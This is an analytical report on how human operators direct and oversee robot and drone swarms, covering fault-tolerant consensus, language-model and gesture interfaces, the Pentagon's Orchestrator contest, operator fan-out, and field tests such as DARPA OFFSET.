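The rest of the swarm also needs a rule for responding when a drone goes silent. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) simulates drones that hold positions of varying importance in a picture and notice a failure only when another drone's messages stop. After half the drones had failed, the survivors restored 90% of the important part of the picture in 96% of runs. After three-quarters had failed, they did so in 71% of runs, compared with 88% for a rival method. But a drone also goes silent if only its transmitter fails, so a replacement could fly into an occupied position unless it first checks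 that the position is empty.

The operator has to set these rules in advance, because an order to return cannot reach a robot that has lost contact. The robots also need the base position, safe heights and battery reserves before they lose contact. They should all have the same rule, since the swarm will split if half the robots hold position and half return. The operator also needs to know the rule to work out where to search. A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second that holds position after 20 seconds of silence will be within 10 metres of where it lost contact, while one that continues for ten minutes could be 300 metres away.

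An operator waiting for the flock to settle sends nothing, and the robots can't distinguish this silence from a dead link. The operator's computer should therefore send a short "still here" message at regular intervals. Commands should also carry an expiry time, so that an old one doesn't take effect when the link returns.

### Reaching agreement despite faulty or deceptive robots

A robot that ignores its neighbours can turn the whole flock to its own heading, just as one that receives nothing can. Researchers call a robot malicious if it breaks the averaging rule but sends all its neighbours the same value, and Byzantine if it may also send different values to different neighbours. A robot can behave in either way simply because it is broken.

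The usual defence is to ignore extreme values. Each robot discards up to F of its neighbours' highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest below, then averages the rest with its own, where F is the number of bad robots it allows for. Suppose a robot heading 10 degrees east of north receives headings of 0, 5, 12, 20 and 170 degrees. A plain average gives 36 degrees. With F = 1, the robot drops 0 and 170 and gets about 12.

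This filter works only if good information can still get through. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside that group. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, restate the guarantee that the filter works in a (2F + 1)-robust network when no good robot has more than F Byzantine neighbours. A chain is only 1-robust, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one Byzantine robot. In a fully linked swarm of 30, it covers up to 7 Byzantine robots, and a related condition covers up to 14 malicious ones. Lee and Panagou also design networks that achieve maximum robustness with the fewest possible links.

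No known method checks robustness quickly in large networks. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) offers a simpler test. Good robots are sure to reach agreement despite F malicious ones if each good robot keeps at least ⌊n/2⌋ + F neighbours, where n is the total number of robots. In a simulation, 11 robots, two of them malicious, were ordered to scatter in four directions, but they stopped spreading out so that each good robot kept the required seven neighbours. The guarantee assumes that malicious robots send false data but move normally.

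Isolating suspected robots can prevent the rest of the swarm from agreeing. In an example from *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025), isolating two Byzantine robots left the good ones too poorly linked to agree. The paper's method restored agreement by building new links. For networks too sparse for every robot to agree, *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) presents a method that guarantees at least some followers will agree with their leader.

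*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which robots decide which neighbours to trust from their radio signals, for example the direction a signal arrives from, instead of from the content of their messages. Each transmission gets a trust score from 0 to 1, and a robot listens to neighbours whose scores have averaged at least 0.5. If good neighbours average 0.6 and bad ones 0.4, the chance of misjudging a given neighbour is at most 14% after 100 messages and 0.25% after 300. While the averages are still unreliable, each robot stays close to its own starting value. Relaxing this sooner gives faster but less accurate agreement. The method works with any number of bad robots, provided the good robots form an adequate network by themselves and no robot can fake its signal.

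Bad robots can keep arriving in swarms that accept new members. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), robots vote each other out through a shared record that is hard to tamper with. They submit lists of robots to remove, and a robot has to leave if at least half of the lists name it. In one simulated test, a healthy swarm of 12 received pairs of bad robots at intervals, plus two more for every robot removed. When newcomers had to contribute ten valid estimates before voting, the bad robots' share peaked at up to 80% but fell below 33% once no more arrived. When one estimate was enough, their share reached 100% and stayed high. A single run of each setting with eight real robots gave similar results.

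| Method | Bad robots it withstands | Network it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding extreme values | F Byzantine neighbours per good robot | (2F + 1)-robust |
| Keeping enough neighbours | F malicious robots in total | F plus half the swarm as neighbours of each good robot |
| Trust from radio signals | No fixed number | Good robots connected well enough to agree without the bad ones |
| Voting robots out | No guarantee; recovered from a peak of 80% in one test | Enough honest robots to keep the shared record running |

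Voting also removed some honest robots. The detection rule treats nearly identical reports as a sign of collusion, so it flagged honest robots as suspects as they approached agreement.

None of these defences corrects a bias that the honest robots share. If 29 compasses read 10 degrees too far east and one robot has a good satellite fix, that robot's heading is the extreme value, and the filter discards it. An operator who knows which robot has the fix must tell the others to exempt that robot's heading from the filter.

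## Using software or a helper robot to translate the operator's intent

An order such as "trust robot 7's compass" is short, but carrying it out requires changing a setting on every other robot. Several research groups have built systems that let the operator send a short statement of purpose, which software or a robot nearer the swarm turns into detailed control, usually through one of the four basic kinds of command described earlier.

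Translating the operator's intent can save a lot of bandwidth. "Search the north side but stay off the road" has 43 characters, or 344 bits at one byte each, so an acoustic link of 100 bits a second carries it in about 3.4 seconds. Sending thirty robots ten two-byte waypoints each would take 48 seconds, and the operator would have to send more whenever the robots met an obstacle. The saving disappears if the translator is at the operator's end of the link and sends those waypoints from there.

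A translator also adds a source of error. Without one, the swarm departs from the operator's intent mainly because each robot misjudges its own position and heading. A translator can select the wrong place, shape or goal, and every robot then makes the same mistake, as they would if their compasses all had the same bias.

### Drawing a formation in the air

Suresh and Martínez (2018), in *Gesture based Human-Swarm Interactions for Formation Control using interpreters*, built a system that lets a person draw a shape with arm movements for a swarm to form. It has five steps:

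1. An armband measures muscle activity and arm movement. Software recognises five gestures, which replace mouse clicks and scrolling, after a minute of training on the user's own gestures. Arm movements control the pointer.
2. The user draws a polygon on a screen and sets its rotation, size and position. The screen shows the decoded drawing, so the user can spot a misread gesture.
3. The interpreter spaces the robots' target positions evenly inside the polygon.
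4. A planner works out a series of intermediate shapes. It penalises large changes between them, so that a person can follow the transition. It also chooses the robots' communication range for each shape, weighing connectivity against energy use.
5. The interpreter sends each intermediate goal once. The robots reach it by exchanging positions with their neighbours and using consensus to estimate the swarm's centre.

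Describing a four-sided shape takes 12 numbers: eight for the corners, two for the position, and one each for rotation and size. Describing eight intermediate formations for 50 robots takes over 800. If the interpreter is on the swarm's side of the slow link, the operator has to send only the 12 numbers over it.

In the published simulation, 50 robots reached the final shape through eight intermediate goals. The proof that they will reach it holds only if their network is connected and its links stay the same while they move toward each goal. The simulation did not include collision avoidance.

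Suresh and Martínez compared the armband with a mouse by having a user trace a pentagon for a minute, five times with each device. The average error was about 0.040 with the armband and 0.030 with the mouse (they give no units), and the user averaged 5.8 loops a minute with the armband and 8.2 with the mouse. The last armband trial was the most accurate, which they take as a sign that people adapt quickly. But the user completed only five loops in that trial, and the two armband trials with seven loops had the largest errors, so slowing down may explain the improvement.

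The paper cites earlier gesture-recognition tests with an average accuracy of over 90%. At 90%, the system would correctly recognise all five gestures needed to place four corners and a centre only 59% of the time, so users need to see the decoded shape before the swarm moves.

### Herding with a helper robot

Some swarms, such as birds near an airport or fish in a farm, can't receive orders. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) tested a method based on how a shepherd works with a sheepdog. The person commands a helper robot, and the swarm moves away from the robot.

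The simulated animals follow Reynolds's three flocking rules, plus a push away from the helper proportional to 1/d − 1/r, where d is the distance to the helper and r is the distance at which its influence ends. If r is 10 metres, the push is four times as strong at 2 metres as at 5 metres. The nearest animals therefore react most, and their motion spreads to the rest through the flocking rules.

The operator can drive the helper with a joystick or choose from four motion commands. "Flank left" and "flank right" send it around the flock in an arc, "drive" makes it push the flock towards a pen, and "stop" makes it hold position. To plan the path, software draws the smallest convex outline around the flock and averages the outline's corners to find a centre. It then measures the distance from the centre to the farthest corner. For "drive", the helper goes to the side of the flock opposite the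 pen, at that distance from the centre plus a set clearance. If the pen is to the north, the farthest corner is 6 metres from the centre and the clearance is 3 metres, the helper goes to a point 9 metres south of the centre. The software keeps updating this point as the flock moves.

Twenty-four people tried both methods in virtual reality. After a practice trial with each, they had 90 seconds to pen as many of 25 animals as they could, once with a tight flock and once with a loose one.

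| | Direct driving | Motion commands |
|---|---|---|
| Average number penned | 10 | 20 |
| Workload rating, 21-point scale | 11.87 | 9.66 |
| People who preferred it | 10 | 14 |

The differences in score and workload were significant (p < 0.001). The advantage of the commands did not differ significantly between the two flocks (p = 0.133), although Yadav and colleagues had expected it to be larger for the loose flock. Fourteen people suggested combining the methods, for example by letting the user take over when the flock splits.

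The commands simplified the controls, but they also relied on software that had the positions of the pen and every animal. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better human decisions and how much from the software. A third condition, in which the helper herded by itself, would have shown what the person added.

Each command, chosen from four, takes two bits, while the joystick described earlier, at 160 bits a second, would use 14,400 bits in a 90-second trial. A helper that plans its own path can also keep working between commands on a delayed link. But the study did not test delay, and a real helper would lose sight of some animals. Strays can also distort the outline. The software ignored groups of one or two, but it would still include a group of three 30 metres away, which could leave the helper too far from the main flock to push it.

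### Turning speech or text into a plan

A large language model, a program that generates text after training on a great deal of it, can turn an ordinary sentence into a plan. It can also put steps in the wrong order or include steps that the robots can't perform. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, combine a language model with linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events that uses terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their system plans the response to an emergency at a chemical plant:

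1. The robots' cameras find objects, and software labels each one as a task, such as a fire, or a resource, such as water.
2. Experts have already written the emergency rules as logical formulas. Software turns these into an automaton, which is a map of the mission's possible stages and the permitted steps between them. It then searches for a permitted order of tasks that completes the mission, and divides the tasks among groups of robots.
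3. For each task, the language model receives the most similar procedure from a library and drafts alternative sequences of subtasks, such as inspecting a fire, spraying water and monitoring the result.
4. The operator corrects or confirms the draft.
5. Another program chooses a sequence and assigns its subtasks to robots with the right skills.
6. During the mission, the automaton tracks which tasks are finished and shows whether a permitted way to complete the mission remains.

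The logic checks that tasks happen in a permitted order and that the mission can finish. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a separate scheduler has to keep the mission short. The logic also can't check whether a label is correct or whether a robot can do what the plan assumes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their planner makes optimistic assumptions about actions such as fetching water.

The logic also cannot show that a formula expresses what its writers meant. Read literally, one clause of the published formula requires that at every moment someone is trapped or poisoned, or a rescue is under way. This makes no sense for a plant where nobody is hurt.

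Operators can correct a label, revise a plan by text or voice, give a subtask to a different robot, mark an area to explore, or trigger a robot's action directly. In one example, the software labelled a disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, and the rescue that needed the disinfectant could not go ahead until an expert corrected the label. In another, it labelled green smoke as a resource, and an expert changed the label to toxic gas.

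Chen and colleagues measured the value of these checks by removing them. Without them, the system still produced a plan every time, but its score for matching the experts' plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. This is good evidence that a plan can pass the automatic checks and still be poor.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulation: 40 robots, one operator, 11 minutes | 41 tasks, 155 subtasks, 140 operator actions |
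| Simulated comparison with other planning methods | 96% of tasks completed, against 76% for the next best |
| 18 volunteers, planning with and without the system | Plan quality 9.0 against 7.9; non-experts took 48 seconds against 101 |
| Real robots: eight robots, three operators, 10 minutes | All 8 tasks completed, with about 50 operator actions |

The abstract describes the operator's involvement as sparse, but the operator took 140 actions in 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds. The abstract also reports a 77% drop in interventions, from 3.49 to 0.79. But operator actions averaged 3.4 per task in simulation and about six in the test with real robots, so these figures may count different things. The abstract reports a 49% reduction in "physiological stress", but in the main text that figure comes from a workload questionnaire, and measured stress fell by 11.2%.

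The test with real robots used Wi-Fi with a 50-millisecond delay and a motion-capture system for localisation, so it provides little evidence of how the system would perform over slow links or with robots that lose track of their position. Chen and colleagues state that their system assumes perfect, continuous communication.

A swarm that loses its link would need a translator on board, which favours small models. According to the main text, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) ran on the operators' tablets, but the supplement says that a central workstation ran the tablets' programs because the tablets lacked the computing power. In the researchers' comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model produced a successful plan 85% of the time, a version with 1.7 billion parameters never did, and the largest models always did. Newer small models may do better.

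*SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) relies on the user's choice instead of formal checks. The user enters keywords, a language model suggests four commands, and the user picks one or writes another, then chooses which robot receives it. The system scores each suggestion as 0.6 plus 0.4 times its overlap with the keywords, where overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. For the keywords "move", "forward" and "patrol", the command "move forward and patrol" scores 0.9. "Move forward but do not patrol" would still score 0.8, because the formula ignores the words' meaning.

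SwarmChat then applies simple rules to identify the user's intent. "Patrol" should activate patrol mode and "go" should activate navigation, but the published results show "run right" activating patrol mode too. Eumi and colleagues report high user satisfaction, but they calculate the ratings with a formula and leave large-scale user studies to future work.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose an operator tells a swarm of ground robots to "search the north side but stay off the road". On the map, the north side consists of areas A, B and C, with a road between B and C. A system like that of Chen and colleagues could handle the order as follows, although their experts wrote the rules in advance and this order would need a new formula:

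1. Translation: the language model turns the order into two rules. The robots must eventually search A, B and C, and they must always stay off the road.
2. Checking: the first plan goes from A to B and then across the road to C. The automaton has no permitted step onto the road, so the software rejects the plan. A second plan, which reaches C through an underpass, is acceptable. Without an underpass, no plan could satisfy both rules, and the operator would have to decide whether to skip C or allow a crossing.
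3. Confirmation: the operator sees the three areas, the route and the road on a map, and approves the plan.
4. Execution: each robot follows its part of the route and stops if its estimated position reaches the road. If position errors are about a metre, the forbidden strip should extend at least 2 metres beyond the road on each side, because a robot can be on the road while its own estimate puts it on the verge.

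The check catches the illegal crossing because the rule and the plan refer to the same road, but it can't catch a misreading of "the north side". If the operator meant the north side of a warehouse and the model chose the north side of the whole site, the swarm could search the wrong areas while staying off the road. More rules about A, B and C would not help, because those are the wrong areas. The check would also miss a translation that omits "stay off the road", because the software would have no such rule to check.

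Only the operator can catch these errors. They are easier to spot when the system confirms its interpretation by highlighting the areas on a map, because a message such as "searching the north side, avoiding the road" repeats the ambiguity of the original instruction.

Confirming a plan takes longer on a delayed link. If the delay is 10 seconds each way and the translator is on the swarm's side, the order, the proposed plan and the approval each take 10 seconds to arrive, so the robots start after 30 seconds instead of 10. It may be better to split the translation between the operator's computer and the robots. The computer would turn the sentence into areas and restrictions and show them to the operator immediately. After approval, it would send only a one-byte code for each area and for the road, four bytes in all, and the robots would plan their own routes. The computer and the robots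 would need the same map.

### The US Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The US military is trying to develop this kind of translator for mixed groups of drones, boats and ground vehicles. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, commanders can't spare a person to operate each drone the way Ukrainian units do. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy launched a contest with up to $100 million in awards. They want software that can turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles from any maker (DIU, 2026). Companies must pass each round of tests to reach the next.

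Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes the guidance for companies, which includes the sample order "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Another sample order tells vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a named line, so the software has to handle conditions as well as simple commands. It also has to work over an intermittent link and show operators when they can actually reach the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". The guidance gives no evidence that any product meets these requirements.

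In the same week, the Pentagon released a video of an experiment that Breaking Defense describes as apparently related, in which a lead drone and three others struck three simulated tanks. According to the company that supplied the software, one operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. One short demonstration doesn't show how often the method works.

In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two companies selected for the contest. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. DroneDJ names Applied Intuition as the leader of a bid that OpenAI supports, and The Decoder adds that several defence officials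 wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands. Both outlets were relaying Bloomberg's reporting, so neither independently confirms these limits.

Restricting a model to translation keeps it from making some decisions, but a mistranslated order can still send drones to the wrong place. The misreading of "the north side" was entirely a translation error. The operator needs a way to check the interpretation before the drones act on it, regardless of who is legally responsible for the result.

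On 19 November, the US Department of War announced that it had advanced the programme. In the announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department repeats the aim of letting one operator direct a mixed fleet and says the work is building capabilities that reduce operator workload. The announcement includes no test figures. The department plans to publish results when the challenge ends, which suggests the challenge has run longer than the six months Breaking Defense described in January. The most useful results would be how often the software misread an order, how often operators noticed the error before the vehicles moved, and what the vehicles did when the link failed.

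## Judging how many robots one person can direct

One person can send a single order to almost any number of robots, because the effort of giving it stays constant as the fleet grows. But each robot that then needs individual help adds to the operator's work, and each battery that needs changing adds to someone else's.

### What fan-out predicts

Fan-out is estimated as the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus one. This equals the inverse of the share of the operator's time that each robot takes. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* calls this share the robot's attention demand. If a robot takes 20 seconds to instruct and then works alone for 5 minutes, it takes 20/320 of the operator's time, or 6.25%, and fan-out is 16.

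That figure assumes that the operator always knows what each robot needs. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, also counted the time robots spent waiting for attention. This reduced the predicted number of simulated drones one person could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system where people stepped in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. If the operator in the example needs 40 seconds to work out what a robot has been doing before instructing it, each visit takes a minute and fan-out drops to 6.

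*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. An operator who checks after 2 minutes on a robot that could run for 5 has a fan-out of 7 instead of 16. In the paper's user study, the two most common fan-out models both gave estimates that were too high.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that robots work independently, but in a crowded space they block one another, so each extra robot shortens the time that every robot can be left alone. If crowding cuts the neglect time in the example from 300 seconds to 100, fan-out falls from 16 to 6. There can also be too little useful work to go around. In Olsen and Goodrich's example of a world with two targets, a third robot has nothing to do.

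When a swarm works in separate groups, the operator can treat each group as one robot. If a group takes 30 seconds to command and can then run unattended for 90 seconds, the operator can manage four groups of any size. If the swarm splits into six, a full round takes 3 minutes, and each group is left alone for a minute longer than it can run unattended. Groups that share an area also have to stay out of one another's way, and the number of pairs that could conflict rises from 6 with four groups to 15 with six.

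In many large fleets, robots work alone until they get stuck and ask for help. Suppose each robot needs help about once an hour, and each problem takes the operator 30 seconds on average. Fan-out is then 1 + 3,600/30, or 121. But robots get stuck at random times, so a queue forms well before the fleet reaches that size. The figures below come from a standard queueing model in which many machines share one repairer and repair times vary.

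| Robots | Operator's time in use | Average wait before help starts | Robots out of action on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 49% | 27 seconds | 1 |
| 100 | 80% | 1.7 minutes | 4 |
| 120 | 93% | 4 minutes | 8 |
| 150 | Almost 100% | 15 minutes | 30 |

With 150 robots, about 120 are working at any time, and adding more would only lengthen the queue. A drone that asked for help with ten minutes of battery left would usually run out before help came. The model also assumes that robots fail independently. If a network fault stopped 100 robots together, restarting them one by one at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes.

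### Field tests with more than a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It tested mixed fleets of small drones and ground robots in mock towns. Two teams, RISE and CCAST, took part in the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

Neither fleet was a swarm in the strict sense. CCAST had a central dispatcher program that assigned robots to jobs. RISE also depended on a central program for its commands, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes it as more accurately a multi-robot system.

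The RISE operator sketched areas and routes on a map with a laptop and mouse, then attached tactics to them, such as scanning an area from above. In one example, the operator sent out every available robot using nine tactics and 14 sketched parameters. Software then divided the work and planned the paths. By the end of the event, the team was using 174 robots at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

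This is good evidence that one person can assign reconnaissance tasks to that many robots. It is weaker evidence about harder missions, because localisation and sensor errors mostly kept the ground robots from entering buildings. Hardware faults and gaps in the automation also left robots idle at times. Taranta and colleagues say the operator kept sufficient awareness of the situation, but they report no measurement of awareness or workload.

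The operator was one of 13 or 14 people:

| Role | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | 1 | Planned the mission and chose what to do next |
| Swarm operator | 1 | Turned the plan into tactics |
| Health engineer | 1 | Monitored the network and fixed robots remotely |
| Field operations officer | 1 | Ran logistics and safety |
| Field support | 8–9 | Placed, recovered and maintained robots, and watched for danger |
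| Network engineer | 1 | Helped with the network equipment |

Counting all of these people gives about 12 or 13 robots per person. Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer field staff as the technology matures, but they also say they divided the roles according to how much one person could handle without overload. The operator could pass a faulty robot to the health engineer, so another person dealt with some of the exceptions.

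The CCAST team measured the workload of two people, both developers of the system, over twelve shifts, four of which used only simulated robots. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), answers the question in its title with "Yes!". The person in charge wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. They could start parts of a plan prepared beforehand or order a new tactic, such as surveying a building, and let the dispatcher choose the robots. The robots planned their own routes.

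The figure of 100 includes simulated robots. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the commander had 91 real robots and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The commander deployed 103 different robots only after the team had added 30 simulated ones. These totals count robots used over a period, not at the same moment. The next day, more than 100 robots had tasks at once, but all of them were simulated.

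Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise around them. Every five seconds, software combined the readings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The estimates averaged 46.6, and 377 of 12,181 reached overload (3.1%, though the paper gives 3.2%). The commanders' own ratings, converted to a similar scale, averaged 33.

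The overload rate could be too high or too low. The team could not measure visual effort, probably one of the job's main demands, because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, so a burst of visual work could not raise the estimate. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort.

Workload rose more clearly with problems than with the number of robots. One commander's workload averaged 50.5 in the shift with 91 real robots and 48.4 in one with 27. The highest average, 51.9, came from the other commander in a shift with 26 simulated robots. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to get orders through to 30 simulated robots during network faults.

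One commander described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the dispatcher to choose robots. In one case, it might have picked real drones instead of simulated ones, endangering the safety crew, so the commander had to select each robot by hand. The commander also recalled position reports arriving at least half a minute late and said, "We were flying blind." The system's design assumes a reliable link with little delay.

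Launching many robots at once also caused problems. On the visitors' day, robots blocked one another's paths, and the commander had to issue extra orders to free them. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) says the team designed its system for one operator and up to 250 robots, but ended up with a fleet of 183. The paper uses simulation to study how to launch larger swarms from a cramped area.

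CCAST also needed safety spotters, battery changers, someone to set up the dispatcher and a team leader who passed on instructions. Another person walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones disabled in the mock fighting. Adams and colleagues don't give a headcount, but more drones need more battery changes. Batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so keeping 81 drones flying on 15-minute batteries would mean changing one about every 11 seconds.

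Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* omits these conditions. The study supports the narrower claim that an expert with a field crew can task about that many highly autonomous robots, some of them simulated. It measured workload, not how well the missions went, so it cannot show how much the swarm achieved under one person's direction.

### When the size of the swarm changes

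The number of robots an operator has to watch changes as robots fail, recharge and return. In April 2026, Hunt and colleagues reported two online studies of how such changes affect workload. Participants watched clips of drones in four colours flocking across a map for seven seconds. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

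In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two between clips. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16.

After a small increase in the number of drones, people rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. This pattern was weaker when the number changed by eight and disappeared with larger changes. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but it fell after increases of eight or more and improved after decreases of that size.

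Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add robots gradually, and that a large drop in the number may help a tired operator start afresh. The evidence is thin. The researchers graph averages and standard errors but give no effect sizes or significance tests, so it is hard to say whether the differences matter. Participants may also have based each rating partly on the one before, which could produce the same pattern without any lasting effort. Their only task was to watch up to 24 drones and notice if one was missing, which software could often do for them.

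### Sharing a swarm between several people

A second operator adds capacity, but the two have to coordinate. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019), 14 pairs of students used eight real robots to build a simple structure. Under fixed roles, one partner had the robots carry each object to the building area, and the other steered individual robots to push it into place. Under free sharing, both partners had all the controls and divided the work as they liked.

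With fixed roles, the partners differed significantly in how often they used the controls (p = 0.0001). The test statistic implies that the imbalance went the same way in all 14 pairs, and Patel and Pinciroli conclude that the partner in charge of carrying dropped out of the loop. With free sharing, the difference was not significant (p = 0.109), but the statistic implies a split of 10 pairs to 4, so some imbalance may have remained. The fixed roles also came with different controls, which may have caused part of the effect.

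On OFFSET's last day, with 140 real robots in the launch area, both CCAST commanders worked together, one taking the west side of their area and the other the east. The first commander's workload stayed in the normal range, though network faults left them waiting for some of the shift. That commander said the arrangement lowered their workload. The second, whose workload the team did not measure, said it raised theirs. The second commander had to warn the first about conflicting plans and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary.

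A slow link between operators makes coordination harder. *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* (Grosh and Goodrich, 2020) simulated four operators, each with a separate swarm, who had to choose different sites while working either under a leader or as a team of equals. The group with a leader did better when links were good to moderate, while the team of equals did at best slightly better when links were poor. Most differences at particular settings were not significant, and simulated operators cannot show how real people would cope, so the study only weakly supports its conclusion that teams of equals suit poor links.

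### Ukraine's multi-drone control

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (6 November 2026) described a system that troops already used to deliver cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the destination without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each one manually in the final minutes.

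The drones' communications link could be a weak point, although the ministry calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare. Flying without GPS removes the threat of satellite jamming, but the ministry says the drones rely on secure communications, and an operator who takes manual control needs a working link at the end of the flight.

Marking the area takes about the same effort for two drones or twenty, but the final stage takes longer in proportion to the number of drones, because the operator has to fly each one in turn. If each drone needs 3 minutes of manual control, ten drones need 30 minutes. One-click switching shortens the changeover between drones but not the flying time. If all ten arrive together, the last waits 27 minutes, and a drone that can hover for only 10 minutes can wait behind no more than three others.

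Spacing the take-offs avoids this queue, but one operator can still handle only 20 deliveries an hour, however many drones are available. Fan-out is a reasonable guide here because the deliveries are largely independent of each other. With 30 minutes of automatic flight and 3 minutes of manual control per delivery, the fan-out is 11.

According to the ministry, the technology doubled one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month. This suggests that the system is useful in real operations, but it doesn't show how many drones one person can direct. Deliveries could double if each operator directed two drones instead of one, or if the battalion had more drones, more crews or better weather. The ministry gives no starting figure, fleet size, crew size or losses. A stronger test would compare successful deliveries per crew-hour and drone losses before and after the change.

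### Questions to ask about one operator and many robots

Any programme that promises one operator for many robots, including the Pentagon's Orchestrator contest, should be able to answer these questions:

1. How many robots had tasks at the same moment, and how many of them were real? Robots waiting on the ground or used earlier in the day should have a separate count.
2. What did the operator decide? Starting a plan that someone else wrote takes much less attention than choosing targets or replanning when the situation changes.
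3. Who else was working? The count should include planners, safety spotters, maintainers and anyone who took over a faulty robot, as well as the preparation time.
4. How often did a robot need help, and how long did it take? Multiplying these figures by the number of robots gives the operator's hourly load. If it comes close to 60 minutes, robots will face long waits.
5. Which steps still involve one robot at a time? The slowest of these may limit the whole operation, even if every other step is automatic.
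6. What happened when the link slowed down or many robots failed together? An average from a smooth run can't answer this.
7. Did the mission go better than it would have with fewer robots or more operators? A comfortable operator may simply have had little influence over the result.
8. Could someone who didn't build the system do the same after a realistic amount of training?

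## What oversight a person can exercise over a swarm seen in summary

An operator who can comfortably direct a hundred robots may still be unable to prevent one of them from doing harm. Oversight involves four powers: setting the swarm's goals and limits beforehand, approving particular actions, stopping the swarm, and reconstructing events afterwards. Each requires different things from the communication link, so an operator may lose some powers and keep others.

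### What each power needs

| Power | What the person needs to know | Data over the link during the mission | Time | On a poor link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | How the swarm behaves in such conditions, and who is in the area | None, if the robots load the limits before launch | Hours or days beforehand | Survives, if robots can tell when they reach a limit |
| Approving an action | What one robot has found, and what surrounds it | An image or similar, then a few bytes in reply | Seconds to minutes per action | Fails, and the robot must hold back or act without approval |
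| Stopping the swarm | That something is going wrong, and where | Recent reports, then a few bytes | Less time than the harm takes to happen | Fails, unless the robots stop by themselves |
| Reconstructing events | What each robot sensed, received and did, and what the operator saw | None, if the robots bring their records back | Days or weeks afterwards | Survives if the records do |

A robot can keep to a limit only as accurately as it can measure the quantity being limited. It can obey "stay inside this area" without a communication link, but it has to know where it is. If its dead reckoning drifts by 2% of the distance travelled, then after 5 kilometres it can be 100 metres outside the boundary when it estimates that it is on it. A time limit such as "stop after 20 minutes" needs only a clock, so it is a useful backup where localisation is poor.

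Approval usually needs the most bandwidth, because a person has to look at one thing in detail. A 20-kilobyte image takes 1.6 seconds to arrive at 100 kilobits a second, but nearly 27 minutes at 100 bits a second. The label "tank, 90%" would arrive in under a second on the slower link, but the person would have to approve the software's conclusion without being able to check it.

A robot that records 100 bytes ten times a second, so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened, produces 3.6 megabytes an hour. That is easy to store but would take over three days to send at 100 bits a second, so the robot has to bring it home. One-way attack drones don't return, so they would have to send a short final record before impact. Investigators also need the robots' clocks to agree. If robots react to one another within a second but their clocks differ by two seconds, investigators can't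 tell from the records which one turned first.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

Suppose the operator's picture is 10 seconds old, the operator takes 5 seconds to decide, and the order takes 10 seconds to arrive. By then, the robot has moved for 25 seconds since the moment shown on the screen. It has travelled 12.5 metres at 0.5 metres a second, or 500 metres at 20 metres a second.

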